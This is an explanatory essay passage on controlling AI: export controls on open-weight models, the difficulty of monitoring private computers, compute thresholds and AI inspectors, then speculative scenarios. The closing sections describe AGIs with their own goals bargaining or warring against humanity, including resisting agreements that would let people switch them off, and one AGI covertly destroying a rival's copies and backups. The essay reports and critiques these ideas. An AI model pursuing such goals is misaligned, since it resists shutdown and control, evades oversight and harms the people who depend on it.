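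Hosted models are much easier to control than open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which a government letter could not switch off for everyone. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for all its customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

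By late 2026 Washington had not restricted Chinese open-weight models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials were considering a milder rule requiring companies to disclose publicly when they use such models. The First Amendment might limit a stricter rule. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to protect free speech anyway.

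China may do more than the United States to slow the spread of open-weight models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft controls on the technology behind China's most advanced models. The thresholds include 10^26 operations of computing, two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten. Kimi K3 exceeds the size threshold, while the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 is about a fiftieth of the threshold size. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the Chinese company has also set conditions under which it would restrict the release of its own weights.

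If both countries kept their best weights at home, fewer states and criminals would have them, but each government would have less access to the other's AI and so more reason to fear it. Open release spreads a dangerous ability to everyone, but it also prevents anyone from monopolising that ability or losing it in a missile strike.

### What would policing private computers require?

Controls on developers and cloud companies don't reach a model already on someone's own computer. To find such models, a government would have to know who owned every capable computer and what each was running. It could license graphics cards, or require chips to report on the work they do. It could also search homes and offices, though an encrypted file of weights looks like any other encrypted file.

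If monitoring software wrongly reported one in a thousand of the roughly 75 million AI-capable PCs and Macs in the United States, officials would have about 75,000 innocent owners to investigate. The draft treaty on superintelligence would avoid most of these false reports by monitoring only hardware equivalent to at least 16 H100s, or about 160 gaming cards if each does a tenth of an H100's work. Nearly all private computers, and any AI that could run on them, would therefore go unmonitored.

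Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a site's code and report only whether it was building a dangerous model. They expect this to be useful if AI development one day needs less computing. Installing inspectors in a few hundred data centres would be a large diplomatic task, but putting one in every private computer would require each government to monitor its own citizens closely and let its rival check that it was doing so.

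An attacker would face a worse problem, because it would have to police computers in the enemy's country. Neither bombing nor export controls can do that. The attacker would need its rival's consent or an army of occupation, and nobody can realistically occupy the United States or China.

### What if AI systems were themselves the parties?

All of this treats AI as something states fight over. Some writers imagine AI systems fighting on their own behalf. No such war has happened and nobody knows whether one could, so what follows is speculation.

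Goldstein considers a war between humanity and AGIs that have their own goals, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as people. He uses the bargaining theory of war, which starts from the fact that war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the prize, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 40% of the prize, to each. Both sides would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40%, so two well-informed sides that trusted each other would make a deal.

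He thinks deals between people and AIs would be unusually hard to reach. Neither side could easily judge who would win a war, because AI abilities are hard to measure and there have been no such wars to learn from. AIs might also grow stronger so quickly that people couldn't trust them to keep an agreement. An agreement that let people switch the AIs off would be just as hard to reach, because it would itself give one side more power.

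A war would also be difficult to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. AIs might have no cities, civilians or territory, and their data centres might stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating some symmetry, for example by publishing a list that matches each human city to a cluster of AI computing, or by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. Cheap local AI would make the list harder to draw up, because if the AIs ran on millions of private machines, there would be no clusters to include.

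A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, writing as A. Nobody, imagines a war between AGIs. The attacker would wait until it could reach every running copy and backup of its rival, then destroy them all at once. People would notice only that an advanced AI had stopped working for no clear reason. A. Nobody concedes that hidden copies might survive, and the winner would then have to keep searching for them.

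The essay also claims that a single AGI built to destroy others would force all the rest to attack first. That doesn't follow if attacks often fail, because any copy that survives becomes an enemy that knows who attacked it. The claim is weakest where AI is easy to copy and runs on small machines. As evidence, the essay predicts a series of unexplained failures in advanced AI projects, but these would be hard to tell apart from ordinary software faults.
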